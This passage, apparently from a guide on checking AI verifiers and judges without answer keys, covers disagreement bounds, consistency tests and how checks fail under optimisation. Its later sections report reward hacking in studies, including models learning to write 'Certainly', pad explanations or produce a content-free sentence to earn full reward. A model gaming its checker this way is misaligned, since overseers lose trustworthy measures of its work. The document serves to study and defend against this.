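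The firm can then solve Gorbett and colleagues' formula for *ρ* to learn whether a change made the checkers' errors less correlated or just less frequent. If each checker misses 10% and their joint miss rate is 5.3%, the correlation is 0.47. If the firm replaces the second checker with one that misses 5%, and the joint rate falls to 3%, the correlation falls to 0.38, so most of the improvement came from the new checker's accuracy.

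Two verdicts per wrong item are also enough to estimate the correlation between repeated verdicts from the same checker. If the checker accepts 30% of wrong answers each time and accepts 15.3% both times, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.3<sup>2</sup>) / (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.3.

Finding a true blind spot takes many more verdicts. Han simulated one checker that always accepted a tenth of wrong answers and another that accepted the same tenth 97% of the time. No number of checks by the first could raise the share of right answers above 91%, while with the second the share could approach 100%. The two checkers looked nearly identical with five verdicts per answer but clearly different with 50.

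The firm also needs enough bad steps to test on. If none of 300 bad steps got past both checkers, the 3/*n* rule would put an upper bound of 1% on their joint miss rate, the same rate that independence would have predicted. The model makes an average of one bad step in every two calculations, so the engineers would have to examine about 600 calculations by hand to find 300. Planting errors would take less work but would reveal only the blind spots that someone had thought to test for.

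## Using disagreement and consistency when no answers are known

If one checker accepts a load calculation and another rejects it, one of them has made a mistake. The engineering firm can be sure of this without knowing the right beam size, so it can learn something about its checkers by counting how often they disagree.

Suppose two verifiers give yes-or-no verdicts on the same 100 calculations and disagree on 30. Each disagreement contains exactly one error. On the other 70 calculations, the verifiers are either both right or both wrong. If they are both wrong on *s* of them, the total number of errors is

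30 + 2*s*,

which is at least 30. If both verifiers were more than 85% accurate, each would have made at most 14 errors, for a total of no more than 28. They therefore can't both be more than 85% accurate.

The count does not show which verifier made the errors. One could be perfect and the other 70% accurate. The count also sets no minimum on their accuracy. If they were wrong on all 70 calculations they agreed on, both could be only 15% accurate.

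The same bound holds when there are more than two options. If two models choose different steel sections for a beam, at least one is wrong, and both may be. The bound also applies to the people who write answer keys. Pairs of judges in the Open Proof Corpus agreed 90.4% of the time, so their average error rate must have been at least 4.8%. The Open Proof Corpus estimates the rate at 5%, which is close to this minimum and will be too low if the judges often made the same mistake.

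### Adding a third verifier

When three verifiers give yes-or-no verdicts, they either all agree or split two to one. In each split, at least one verifier is wrong and two of the three pairs disagree, so the total number of errors is at least half the sum of the pairwise disagreements. If A disagrees with B on 30 calculations and with C on 30, and B disagrees with C on 10, there are 35 splits and at least 35 errors.

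The pair that disagrees most still sets the limit on the accuracy that all three verifiers can reach, which here remains 85%. But the third verifier can help to locate the fault. Suppose the firm requires 90% accuracy, or at most ten errors each. A and B can't both meet this standard, because they made at least 30 errors between them, and A and C can't both meet it for the same reason. So either A has fallen short, or B and C both have.

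If the firm knows that at most one verifier is faulty, the faulty one must be A. Assuming that at most one is faulty is risky when B and C are similar models, since they may have made the same mistakes while A was right.

### Trying every possible answer key

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) generalises this reasoning. The overseer sets the accuracy that every judge must reach, then checks whether all the judges would reach it under at least one possible answer key for the test. If no such key exists, at least one judge has fallen short.

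A test with 25 questions and three possible labels has about 847 billion possible answer keys. The method groups them by how many times each label appears, so it has to check only 351 cases. For each case, it works out how many answers each judge could have got right, given how often the judge used each label.

*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) gives an example with only two labels, in which three language models graded another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems as right or wrong. Each grader had to identify more than half of the wrong answers and more than half of the right ones. Mistral Large marked 27 answers wrong, while GPT-4 Turbo marked 234 wrong and 47 right.

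If Mistral Large caught more than half of the wrong answers, there were at most 53 wrong answers. If GPT-4 Turbo recognised more than half of the right answers, there were at most 93 right answers. That makes at most 146 of the 281 answers, so the two graders cannot both meet the requirement, whatever the correct answers are. The true labels, which the alarm did not use, show that both failed. Mistral Large caught 11% of the wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo recognised 48% of the right ones.

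The firm could use the same argument to test claims about false-accept and false-reject rates, knowing only how many calculations each checker rejected. Suppose one checker rejects 20 of the 1,000 load calculations and another rejects 200. If the first checker catches at least half of the flawed calculations, at most 40 are flawed. The second checker must then have rejected at least 160 of the 960 or more sound ones. So either the first checker has a false-accept rate above 50%, or the second has a false-reject rate of at least one in six.

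### What the alarm guarantees

The method never raises a false alarm, provided that the test has a true answer key. The true key is among those the method tries, so if all the judges met the requirement, the method would find at least one key under which they do.

Some tests have no true answer key. For example, when judges compare two chatbot responses, there may be no fact about which is better, so an alarm could mean that the question is at fault and not the judges. A published key can also contain mistakes. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that researchers who build a key from experts' opinions should report the highest accuracy that all the experts could have, given their disagreements.

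The method can signal a problem but can't identify its cause. It also raises no alarm when all the judges make the same error, and it may raise none when only one of them is bad. When Claude Haiku, the third of the graders in the arithmetic example, was paired with Mistral Large, the method raised no alarm, even though Mistral Large missed 89% of the wrong answers.

Corrada-Emmanuel's main example overstates how sensitive the alarm is. Two judges compared 25 pairs of chatbot responses from a benchmark called MT-Bench, and labelled each pair "model A", "model B" or "tie". One judge used these labels 5, 10 and 10 times, and the other used them 4, 18 and 3 times. According to the paper, no answer key lets both judges be more than 50% accurate on every label. But a key with 5, 15 and 5 labels does:

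| Label | Times in the key | First judge right on | Second judge right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 4 (80%) | 4 (80%) |
| Model B | 15 | 10 (67%) | 15 (100%) |
| Tie | 5 | 5 (100%) | 3 (60%) |

This key also fits the paper's counts of how often each pair of labels occurred together, so comparing the judges item by item would not set off the alarm either. According to the second paper, the alarm sounds for any requirement above 46%. But with a key of 6, 15 and 4 labels, both judges could be at least two-thirds accurate on every label, so the alarm would sound only for a requirement above two thirds.

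One judge agreed with the majority of human experts on only 25% of the "model A" pairs, and the other agreed on only 14% of the ties. Both judges failed the 50% requirement, but their disagreements don't prove that they did. The method's logic is sound and the arithmetic example is correct, but an overseer should not expect the alarm to detect every bad judge.

The firm can partly close this gap with an audit. Suppose two checkers disagree on 130 of the 1,000 calculations. Engineers could settle all 130 and count how many each checker got wrong. The checkers share any remaining errors, which lie among the 870 calculations on which they agree. If the engineers redid a random 60 of those and found every verdict right, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of 5% on the share of wrong verdicts among the 870.

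### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The alarm can rule out high accuracy, but the firm may want an estimate of how accurate its checkers are. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) studies errors in patient records and gives a method for estimating how often each observer is wrong when nobody knows the patient's true response. The method starts with a guess at the true responses, such as the majority view, and calculates each observer's error rates as if the guess were correct. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to the observers who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

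Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give a simple formula for three judges whose errors are independent. Let *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> be the error rates of two judges. They agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

*m*<sub>12</sub> = (1 − *e*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *e*<sub>2</sub>) + *e*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub>,

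which can be rearranged as

2*m*<sub>12</sub> − 1 = (1 − 2*e*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − 2*e*<sub>2</sub>).

The quantity 1 − 2*e* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who tosses a coin. Two judges provide one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough. Three judges provide three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first judge is

(1 − 2*e*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup> = (2*m*<sub>12</sub> − 1)(2*m*<sub>13</sub> − 1) / (2*m*<sub>23</sub> − 1).

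If every pair agrees 82% of the time, each bracket on the right is 0.64, so 1 − 2*e*<sub>1</sub> is either 0.8 or −0.8. The judges are therefore either 90% or 10% accurate. Reversing every verdict would leave the agreement rates unchanged, so the overseer has to assume that the judges do better than chance.

The 90% figure also requires each judge to be equally accurate on sound and flawed calculations. If half the calculations are flawed and the judges are alike, but better at one kind than the other, their accuracy could be as low as 88%. The estimate is badly wrong unless the judges do better than chance on both kinds. Suppose three judges each accept 90% of calculations at random. Any two of them will both accept 81% of calculations and both reject 1%, so they agree on 82%. If half the calculations are flawed, each judge is right only 50% of the time.

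Looking at which verdicts the checkers gave would expose this, because any two would accept the same calculation only as often as chance predicts. Dawid and Skene's method uses this information, but agreement rates discard it, and Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues criticize the formula partly for this reason. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) adds that the formula's square root can produce an accuracy that no judge could have on a finite test. This is a valid objection to using the formula to count errors exactly on one test, but it matters less for a rough estimate of a judge's long-run accuracy.

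### When the judges share a belief

A more serious problem is that judges can agree for reasons other than being right. Suppose the three checkers don't respond to whether a calculation is sound but to a belief that they share, perhaps because all of them learned the same reading of the building code. Each one's verdict matches the shared belief 90% of the time, with independent slips the other 10%. Every pair still agrees 82% of the time. If the belief is right 70% of the time, each checker's accuracy is

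0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%.

The formula would still give 90%. It would also lead the firm to expect a majority of the three to be right 97% of the time, when the true figure would be 69%.

Checking more calculations would not reveal the mistake. If the shared belief implies accepting and rejecting equally often, and half the calculations are sound, every pattern of votes is exactly as common as it would be with three independent checkers who were 90% accurate. In statistics, a quantity is not *identifiable* when different values of it would produce the same data. The checkers' accuracy is not identifiable from their verdicts without an assumption about why they agree.

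Errors were not independent even in a system whose designers had worked to make them so. Platanios and colleagues tested their formula on NELL, a program that learned to sort noun phrases into categories such as rivers and animals. Its classifiers used different evidence, such as the adjectives or the verbs that appeared near a phrase. Pairs of classifiers still made errors together roughly nine times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. The formula's estimates of error rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points, and some were impossible.

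If judges' errors are not assumed to be independent, agreement rates alone cannot determine the error rates. Three judges have seven unknown error rates: one for each judge, one for each pair erring together, and one for all three erring together. Their agreement rates provide only four equations. Platanios and colleagues chose the solution in which the errors were as close to independent as the data allowed. On NELL, with four classifiers, this reduced the average gap between estimated and true error rates to 0.5 percentage points. On a second task, which used brain scans to tell which of two story passages a person was reading, the average gap was 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight.

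These results are encouraging, but the researchers needed the true labels to learn that the method worked much better on one task than on the other. An overseer without labels would not know which task was more like their own. The preference for nearly independent errors is also hard to justify for language models, whose errors are often strongly correlated.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a perfect test for comparison. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that two tests may share errors because they measure the same biomarker, or because both tend to miss mild cases. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that ignoring this dependence between tests biased the estimates of accuracy. But wrongly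 assuming independence was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. This is a reason for the firm not to pick its best checker and score the others against it.

Known logical relations between answers can supply some of the missing information. A later paper with the same title as the 2014 one, by Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), uses rules such as "nothing is both a city and an animal". If one classifier calls a phrase a city and another calls it an animal, at least one is wrong. Such rules can also distinguish 90% accuracy from 10%, because many phrases are neither cities nor animals, and reversing every answer would label them as both. On four datasets, the method's estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracy.

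A small amount of ground truth can also distinguish a more accurate checker from a less accurate one. If the firm's engineers redo a random 20 of the calculations, a checker that is 90% accurate should be right on about 18, and one that is 66% accurate on about 13. The less accurate checker would have less than a 2% chance of getting 18 or more right.

### Testing one model against itself

An overseer can check a model's answers against each other even when there is only one model. The overseer asks two questions whose correct answers must be related in a particular way, and checks whether the model's answers have that relationship. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing* and use it on programs whose correct output they don't know.

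Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to three kinds of judgment that people can't easily mark right or wrong. They started with Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A beginner can't tell whether a rating is correct, but can see that some pairs of positions should have the same rating. For example, if a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change who is winning.

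| Change to the position | Rating changed by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the program's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Most of the differences were small, but a few were large. In a position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

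Letting the program search eight times as many positions before giving a rating reduced the number of failures by only a factor of three to seven. Random testing missed many of the worst failures. When Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly modified positions to make the ratings less consistent, they found up to nine times as many failures of a given size. A firm that tests a few hundred ordinary buildings could likewise miss a rare but severe mistake.

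The second kind of judgment was forecasting. GPT-4 estimated the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it wouldn't. The two should add up to 100%, but in 10.9% of cases the total was off by more than 20 percentage points. Rewording a question changed the forecast by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases. The model did worst on a test of conditional probability, which compares the chance of *A* given *B* with the chance of *B* given *A*, with serious violations in 58.8% of cases. To check for randomness, the researchers also asked the same question four times without rewording it. They found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the serious violations in the rewording test.

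For bail decisions, Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real suspects, along with versions of each record altered to be clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. This rate is low compared with the rate for forecasts, probably because each record had only a few features and the model could apply a simple rule to them. Fluri and colleagues point out that such a rule may be consistent without being legally correct, and even a judge who denied everyone bail would pass the test.

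Targeted tests were again the most revealing. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily changed half of its "no violation" predictions.

### Does consistency go with accuracy?

These experiments prove that the models made mistakes, but they don't prove that a more consistent model makes fewer. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does by comparing forecasters' accuracy with their results on ten consistency tests. They used questions about events that had already happened, but too recently for the models to have learned about them in training.

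To put the tests on one scale, they treated each forecast as a price at which the forecaster would accept bets, and calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone who bets against both will profit whoever wins. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite add up to 110%, and would guarantee a profit of about 0.01. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also ten points off, but would guarantee about 0.06, because a mistake matters more when it makes an event look nearly impossible.

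On this measure, consistency about conditional probabilities correlated strongly with accuracy, at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. Other tests were much less informative. Consistency between the probabilities given to an event and its opposite had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy on the first set but −0.36 on the second, where more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

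Part of the relationship may reflect that better models are better at both. For all ten tests together, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. The models' scores on a general knowledge exam correlated only slightly less with the same forecasting results, at 0.55 and 0.38. The study also covered few models, all now out of date.

Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked a forecasting model several related questions and adjusted its answers to make them consistent. This improved the model's results on the consistency tests the system adjusted for, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other consistency tests. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, the rate of serious violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for opposite questions but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for reworded ones.

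Giving the same answer every time is an especially weak form of consistency. In *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model from the Qwen3 family answered 995 factual questions correctly in all 30 attempts. When the researchers added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. Answers held up better when the model knew related facts. In one comparison, accuracy fell by 17.6% for the questions whose related facts it knew best and by 28.8% for those whose related facts it knew worst. However, scoring how well a model knows related facts requires knowing the right answers, and the score predicts whether a correct answer will hold up under misleading context, not whether an answer is correct when no one knows the truth.

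### What passing a varied set of tests adds

For the firm's load calculations, a useful set of tests would include rules that different mistakes would break:

| Test | What should happen | A mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror the floor plan | The beam size stays the same | Misreading positions on the drawing |
| Give the lengths in feet instead of metres | The beam size stays the same | Converting units wrongly |
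| Greatly increase the snow load on a simple roof beam | The beam gets larger | Leaving out the snow load |
| Add up the upward forces at the supports | They equal the total downward load | Losing a load partway through |

A failed test proves that something is wrong only if the rule itself is right. Even a plausible rule like "more weight never allows a smaller beam" can be wrong, because when one beam runs over several supports, extra weight on one span can reduce the bending in the middle of the next. An engineer should therefore approve each rule, especially for the 200 beams that share loads. A failure also doesn't show which answer is wrong. The model may have sized the original beam correctly and made its mistake on the mirrored plan.

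Passing every test does not prove that the beam size is right. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten tests. A model that always leaves out the wind load could pass all four tests in the table, because it would make the same omission each time. The firm would need another test, such as checking whether the beam size changes when the specified site is much windier.

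The strength of the evidence from a pass depends on how often flawed calculations fail the tests. Suppose 10% of the firm's calculations are flawed, and the tests catch 60% of those but also flag 5% of the sound ones, because the model sometimes gets the altered version wrong. Of 1,000 calculations, 40 flawed and 855 sound ones would pass, so the share of flawed calculations would fall from 10% to 4.5%. If the tests caught only 5% of the flawed calculations, sound and flawed ones would be equally likely to pass, so a pass would provide no evidence that a calculation was sound.

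Adding tests helps only if they catch mistakes that the others miss. Ten tests that redraw the same floor plan may all catch the same misreadings, and a single test that changes the wind could catch a mistake they all miss. The firm can measure this on a small set of calculations that engineers have already worked out by hand. For each kind of mistake, such as omitting a load or using the wrong row of a table, the firm could instruct the model to make that mistake in both the original and the altered versions, and record which tests fail. If none fails, passing the whole set provides no assurance against that kind of mistake.

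## Keeping a check valid when models are optimised against it

A false-accept rate measured on ordinary outputs stops holding under *optimisation pressure*, that is, training a model on a verifier's verdicts or picking the outputs that the verifier scores highest. Suppose the engineering firm's checker accepts 1% of wrong load calculations. If the firm keeps asking for new attempts until one passes, a wrong answer gets many chances to be accepted. If the firm trains the model on the checker's verdicts, the model starts to make different mistakes, and the 1% figure was measured only on the old ones.

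### Picking one attempt out of many

Suppose the model cannot size a particular beam, so every attempt is wrong. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of fooling the checker, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> = 63%.

The checker is no worse than before, but the firm discards the attempts that the checker judged correctly and keeps one that it misjudged.

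Now suppose the model sizes the firm's 800 simple beams correctly 90% of the time and never gets the 200 shared-load beams right. The checker accepts every correct calculation, and the firm keeps the first attempt that passes.

| Attempts allowed per beam | Beams with an accepted calculation | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 723 | 3 (0.4%) |
| 10 | 819 | 20 (2.4%) |
| 100 | 927 | 128 (13.8%) |

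Nearly all the extra errors are in the shared-load beams. This is a worst case because repeated attempts are assumed to be independent. If the checker passes wrong calculations much more often for some beams than for others, repeated attempts at the same beam tend to pass or fail together, and fewer wrong calculations get through.

A passing solution is more likely to be wrong if it took many attempts to find. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the probability that a passing solution is wrong as (1 − *α*)*ε*/*ρ*, where *α* is the chance that an attempt is right, *ε* is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong solution, and *ρ* is the share of attempts that pass. With *ε* at 1%, about 9% of passes are false if one attempt in ten passes, and about half are false if one in 50 does. If only one in 100 passes, the checker's mistakes alone could account for all the passes. Human experts who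 rechecked passing solutions found more false passes on problems that had needed more attempts. Language models used as judges underestimated the problem.

A few extra attempts do little harm. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that with *N* attempts, an imperfect verifier's false acceptances lower the success rate by at most *N* times its average false-accept rate. With five attempts and a 1% rate, the success rate therefore falls by at most five percentage points. But *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that when false acceptances are harmful, the best number of attempts is small, or even zero if the harm is great enough, even when the compute used by extra attempts is ignored. This is because the model solves the easy problems early, and the hard ones that remain produce mostly false acceptances.

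The firm should therefore cap the number of attempts and record how many each beam needed. It should also audit calculations that passed the whole procedure, including retries, because testing the checker on single attempts would still give 1%.

### Training changes the mistakes

Training can raise the false-accept rate itself. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals. A program with access to the right answers checked the models' work, and the researchers deliberately introduced one fault at a time into it. With the faultless program, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

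When the program also accepted answers close to the right one, its false-accept rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Almost every answer then earned full reward, so the models stopped improving. Egashira and colleagues next halved the tolerance by accepting errors in only one direction. This lowered the initial false-accept rate but made the final results worse, apparently because it pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate. By the same logic, a checker that accepts beams slightly too small, but not slightly too large, could do more harm than one that accepts slight errors both ways, even though it accepts fewer wrong answers at first.

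Accuracy also depended on what else the model did when it exploited a fault. One faulty program accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and the models learned to begin with that word but still did most of the sum correctly. Another accepted any answer containing "python", and accuracy fell almost to zero because the models learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number.

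Wrongly rejecting good answers was less damaging. Even rejecting every correct answer written in English only delayed training, and one of the models learned to answer in Chinese. These faults were artificial and the task was easy, but the results show that the initial error rate does not reliably predict the effect of training.

### An experiment in which the true quality is known

Outside such simple tasks, there is usually no way to compute how good a model's reasoning is, so a rising reward could mean that the model is reasoning better or that it has got better at exploiting the checker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can score every explanation exactly.

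The task uses *policy gates*, which are programs that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Each gate decides from ten features, such as the requested tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a computer can find every minimal set of features that settles a decision whatever the values of the others. A model explains a decision by citing features. Its score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of cited features that matter, and recall, the share of a minimal set that it cites. If three features settle a decision and the model cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, its precision is 3/8, its recall is 1 and its score is 0.55.

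Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded this exact verifier in seven ways and trained a model of about 4 billion parameters against each version for 150 steps. During training, they also recorded the exact verifier's score for the same explanations, which is the model's true score. It started at 0.731. Before training, they measured each version's *selection error*, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two separate runs.

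| What the verifier rewarded | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quality | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| The right decision only (an outcome check) | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision (sufficiency) | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall without precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Quality, with each feature misread 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| The same, misread 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
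| The same, misread 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Quality as judged by a language model | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Quality under rules with one rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Quality, with similar features lumped together | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

The sufficiency check led to padding. It did not distinguish three relevant features from those three plus five irrelevant ones, so the model learned to cite more. In one run, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5, while the explanations became slightly shorter. By the end, the check's score on new cases was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Rewarding recall alone had a similar effect. Checking only that a load calculation mentions every relevant load would have the same weakness, since the model could list every load in the building code.

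The outcome check ranked explanations no better than chance, and it soon provided almost no training signal. The training method compares several explanations of the same decision and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision and earned full marks, so in 137 of the 150 steps no explanation scored above average and there was nothing to reinforce. Arunkumar and colleagues call the reward saturated and the training starved. The true score hardly changed in this run, but in a later one it fell by about as much as under the sufficiency check, while the reported reward stayed near its maximum.

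Random misreadings weakened the training signal. At a rate of 5% they did little harm, but at 15% and 30% the model ended below its starting score, so the noise did more than slow its learning. The noisy verifier reported a score even lower than the true one, so the damage was visible, unlike with the sufficiency check.

Three verifiers did no clear harm, although they often misjudged how good an explanation was. They usually ranked the better explanation higher, and the training method relies mostly on rankings. The language model judge matched the exact verifier by the end, but that result comes from a single run.

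In the main experiment, selection error and the share of training steps with a usable signal together predicted most of the damage. With both held equal, verifiers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and models, the sufficiency check again did harm, but only 0.02 to 0.10 points, compared with 0.22 originally. They tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it. In the repeat, overrating did 3.2 times as much damage as underrating, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

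The study is also narrow, with no trained model much larger than 4 billion parameters and essentially one family of tasks. Arunkumar and colleagues tried training on 14 real public policies, but the task was too easy for them to measure any damage. A model that had learned to pad also padded on those policies, yet it got the highest combined score of any version, because citing nearly every feature barely lowers the score when most features matter. A summary score can therefore hide padding even when the score is exact.

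### Step checkers under pressure

Process reward models can fail badly when used to train better reasoning. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Under Attack* that models trained on competition mathematics earned process rewards above 0.9 while getting fewer than 4% of the answers right. For one reward model, about 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the researchers reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics. With another, the trained model ended up writing a single sentence containing no mathematics, which earned full reward with 0% accuracy.

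With only 1.5 billion parameters, the trained model probably had little chance of learning to solve such hard problems. A stronger model might have improved its answers as well as its style. But ordinary testing would have given little warning, because when Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions from models that had not trained against the checkers, the scores nearly always changed by less than 0.1.

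*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the wider literature, similarly concludes that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in training, where the models being trained may exploit them severely. Accuracy on a fixed test set may not predict how well either kind of reward model works in use.

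### Training on a model's own agreement

Without an answer key, a developer can have the model answer each question many times, treat the most common answer as correct and reward attempts that match it. For a single question, this can only reinforce the answer the model already tends to give. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the reward drives the probability of the most common answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

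Even so, the method can work surprisingly well. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a case in which it raised the accuracy of a model's majority answers on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. In the paper's own experiment, the model's most common answer was initially wrong on 66 hard problems outside its training set. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

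Their explanation is that each training step adds up the lessons from many problems. The useful parts of these lessons point in a similar direction, so their total grows in proportion to the number of problems, *B*. If the mistakes are unrelated, they partly cancel, and their total grows only in proportion to √*B*, so they shrink relative to the useful part as 1/√*B*. The total of mistakes that share a direction also grows in proportion to *B*, so adding problems doesn't reduce their relative size.

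Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels and comparing the direction of the resulting update with the direction under the true labels. They used a scale where 1 means the same direction and a negative number means the update points away from it. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the score at about 1. Flipping the same share according to a rule about response length lowered the score to 0.29, and flipping about 30% by that rule lowered it to −0.13.

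The main danger for the firm is a mistake that the model's answers share. Training the model on its most common answers might improve it if its mistakes on different beams are unrelated. But if it usually reads the wrong row of the snow table, the most common answer will be wrong for every roof beam, and training will reinforce the misreading.

True labels still worked better. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with the model's own votes as labels and to 84.5% with true labels. Their runs were also short, and longer ones often end in collapse:

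- In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy on new problems collapsed at about the time that the agreement reward suddenly jumped.
- Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that the method helped only models specialised in mathematics. Another model improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.
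- He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, saw a rise followed by a fall with every reward they tried that came from the model's own answers or confidence. The timing depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its accuracy. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse.

Requiring answers to agree across different versions of a question can help keep a check valid. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewards answers that match the most common answer to a reworded question. The accuracy of its votes stayed stable, while that of plain majority voting fell sharply. This method would not correct a misreading of the snow table that persists when the question is reworded.

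Training a model to agree with itself also makes its agreement unreliable as evidence of accuracy. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a model's samples came to agree much faster under majority-vote training than under training with true labels, without a matching gain in accuracy. An overseer who plans to use consistency tests should ask whether the developer has trained the model to be consistent.

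### Training a checker without ground truth

It is safer to use agreement to train a separate checker. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a language model assess each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. They used these votes to train a process reward model, which scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step. A version trained on labels from a model that could see the right answers scored 66.4. The researchers suggest that seeing the right answer led that model to excuse flawed steps in solutions that reached it, which is the bias that VAIR measured.

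They then used these checkers to train a problem-solving model. With the best checker, the model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% after training on true answers. The lead is encouraging but not conclusive, because two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each and the model led by a single problem on each. When the researchers rewarded the model directly for agreeing with itself, it collapsed after 150 steps.

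A fixed checker avoids that collapse because the model can't change the votes it is based on. But the checker will keep any mistake that most of the 16 assessments shared, and the model can still exploit the checker. When part of the reward was the share of correct steps, the model split simple operations into many trivial steps to raise that share. Under another reward formula, it put the whole solution into one step.

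### Auditing a checker before training

The firm can measure a checker's selection error before any training. Engineers would prepare pairs of calculations in which they know which is better, including some calculations that are padded and some that reach the right answer but omit a load. They would count how often the checker prefers the worse calculation. An outcome check would give both calculations the same score in many of these pairs, so its selection error would be near one half, and the firm would know not to use it to train reasoning.

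The audit should also show whether the checker tends to overrate or underrate the calculations. If the firm has to accept some errors, a checker that is too strict is usually safer than one that is too lenient. Egashira and colleagues found that false rejections mostly delayed training, while false acceptances stopped or reversed it. Arunkumar and colleagues also found overrating more harmful than underrating, but they cite an experiment on school mathematics in which random false rejections did more damage than random false acceptances. Strictness also does harm if the checker rejects every calculation for shared-load beams, because the model then can't learn anything about them.

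An audit covers only the flaws someone thought to include. Tiwari and colleagues therefore recommend a trial in which a model trains against the checker before anyone relies on the checker. The firm could run the trial on beams its engineers have already worked out by hand, and stop if the checker's scores rose while the share of right answers did not. It should judge the results by the final answers rather than by whether the traces mention shortcuts, because training pressure on written reasoning can hide shortcuts, as happened when Google accidentally penalised such reasoning.

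### Keeping a check that training never touches

The firm also needs a check that is not used in training or selection, such as a random sample of calculations that engineers redo by hand. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, only the exact verifier running in the background showed that quality was falling.

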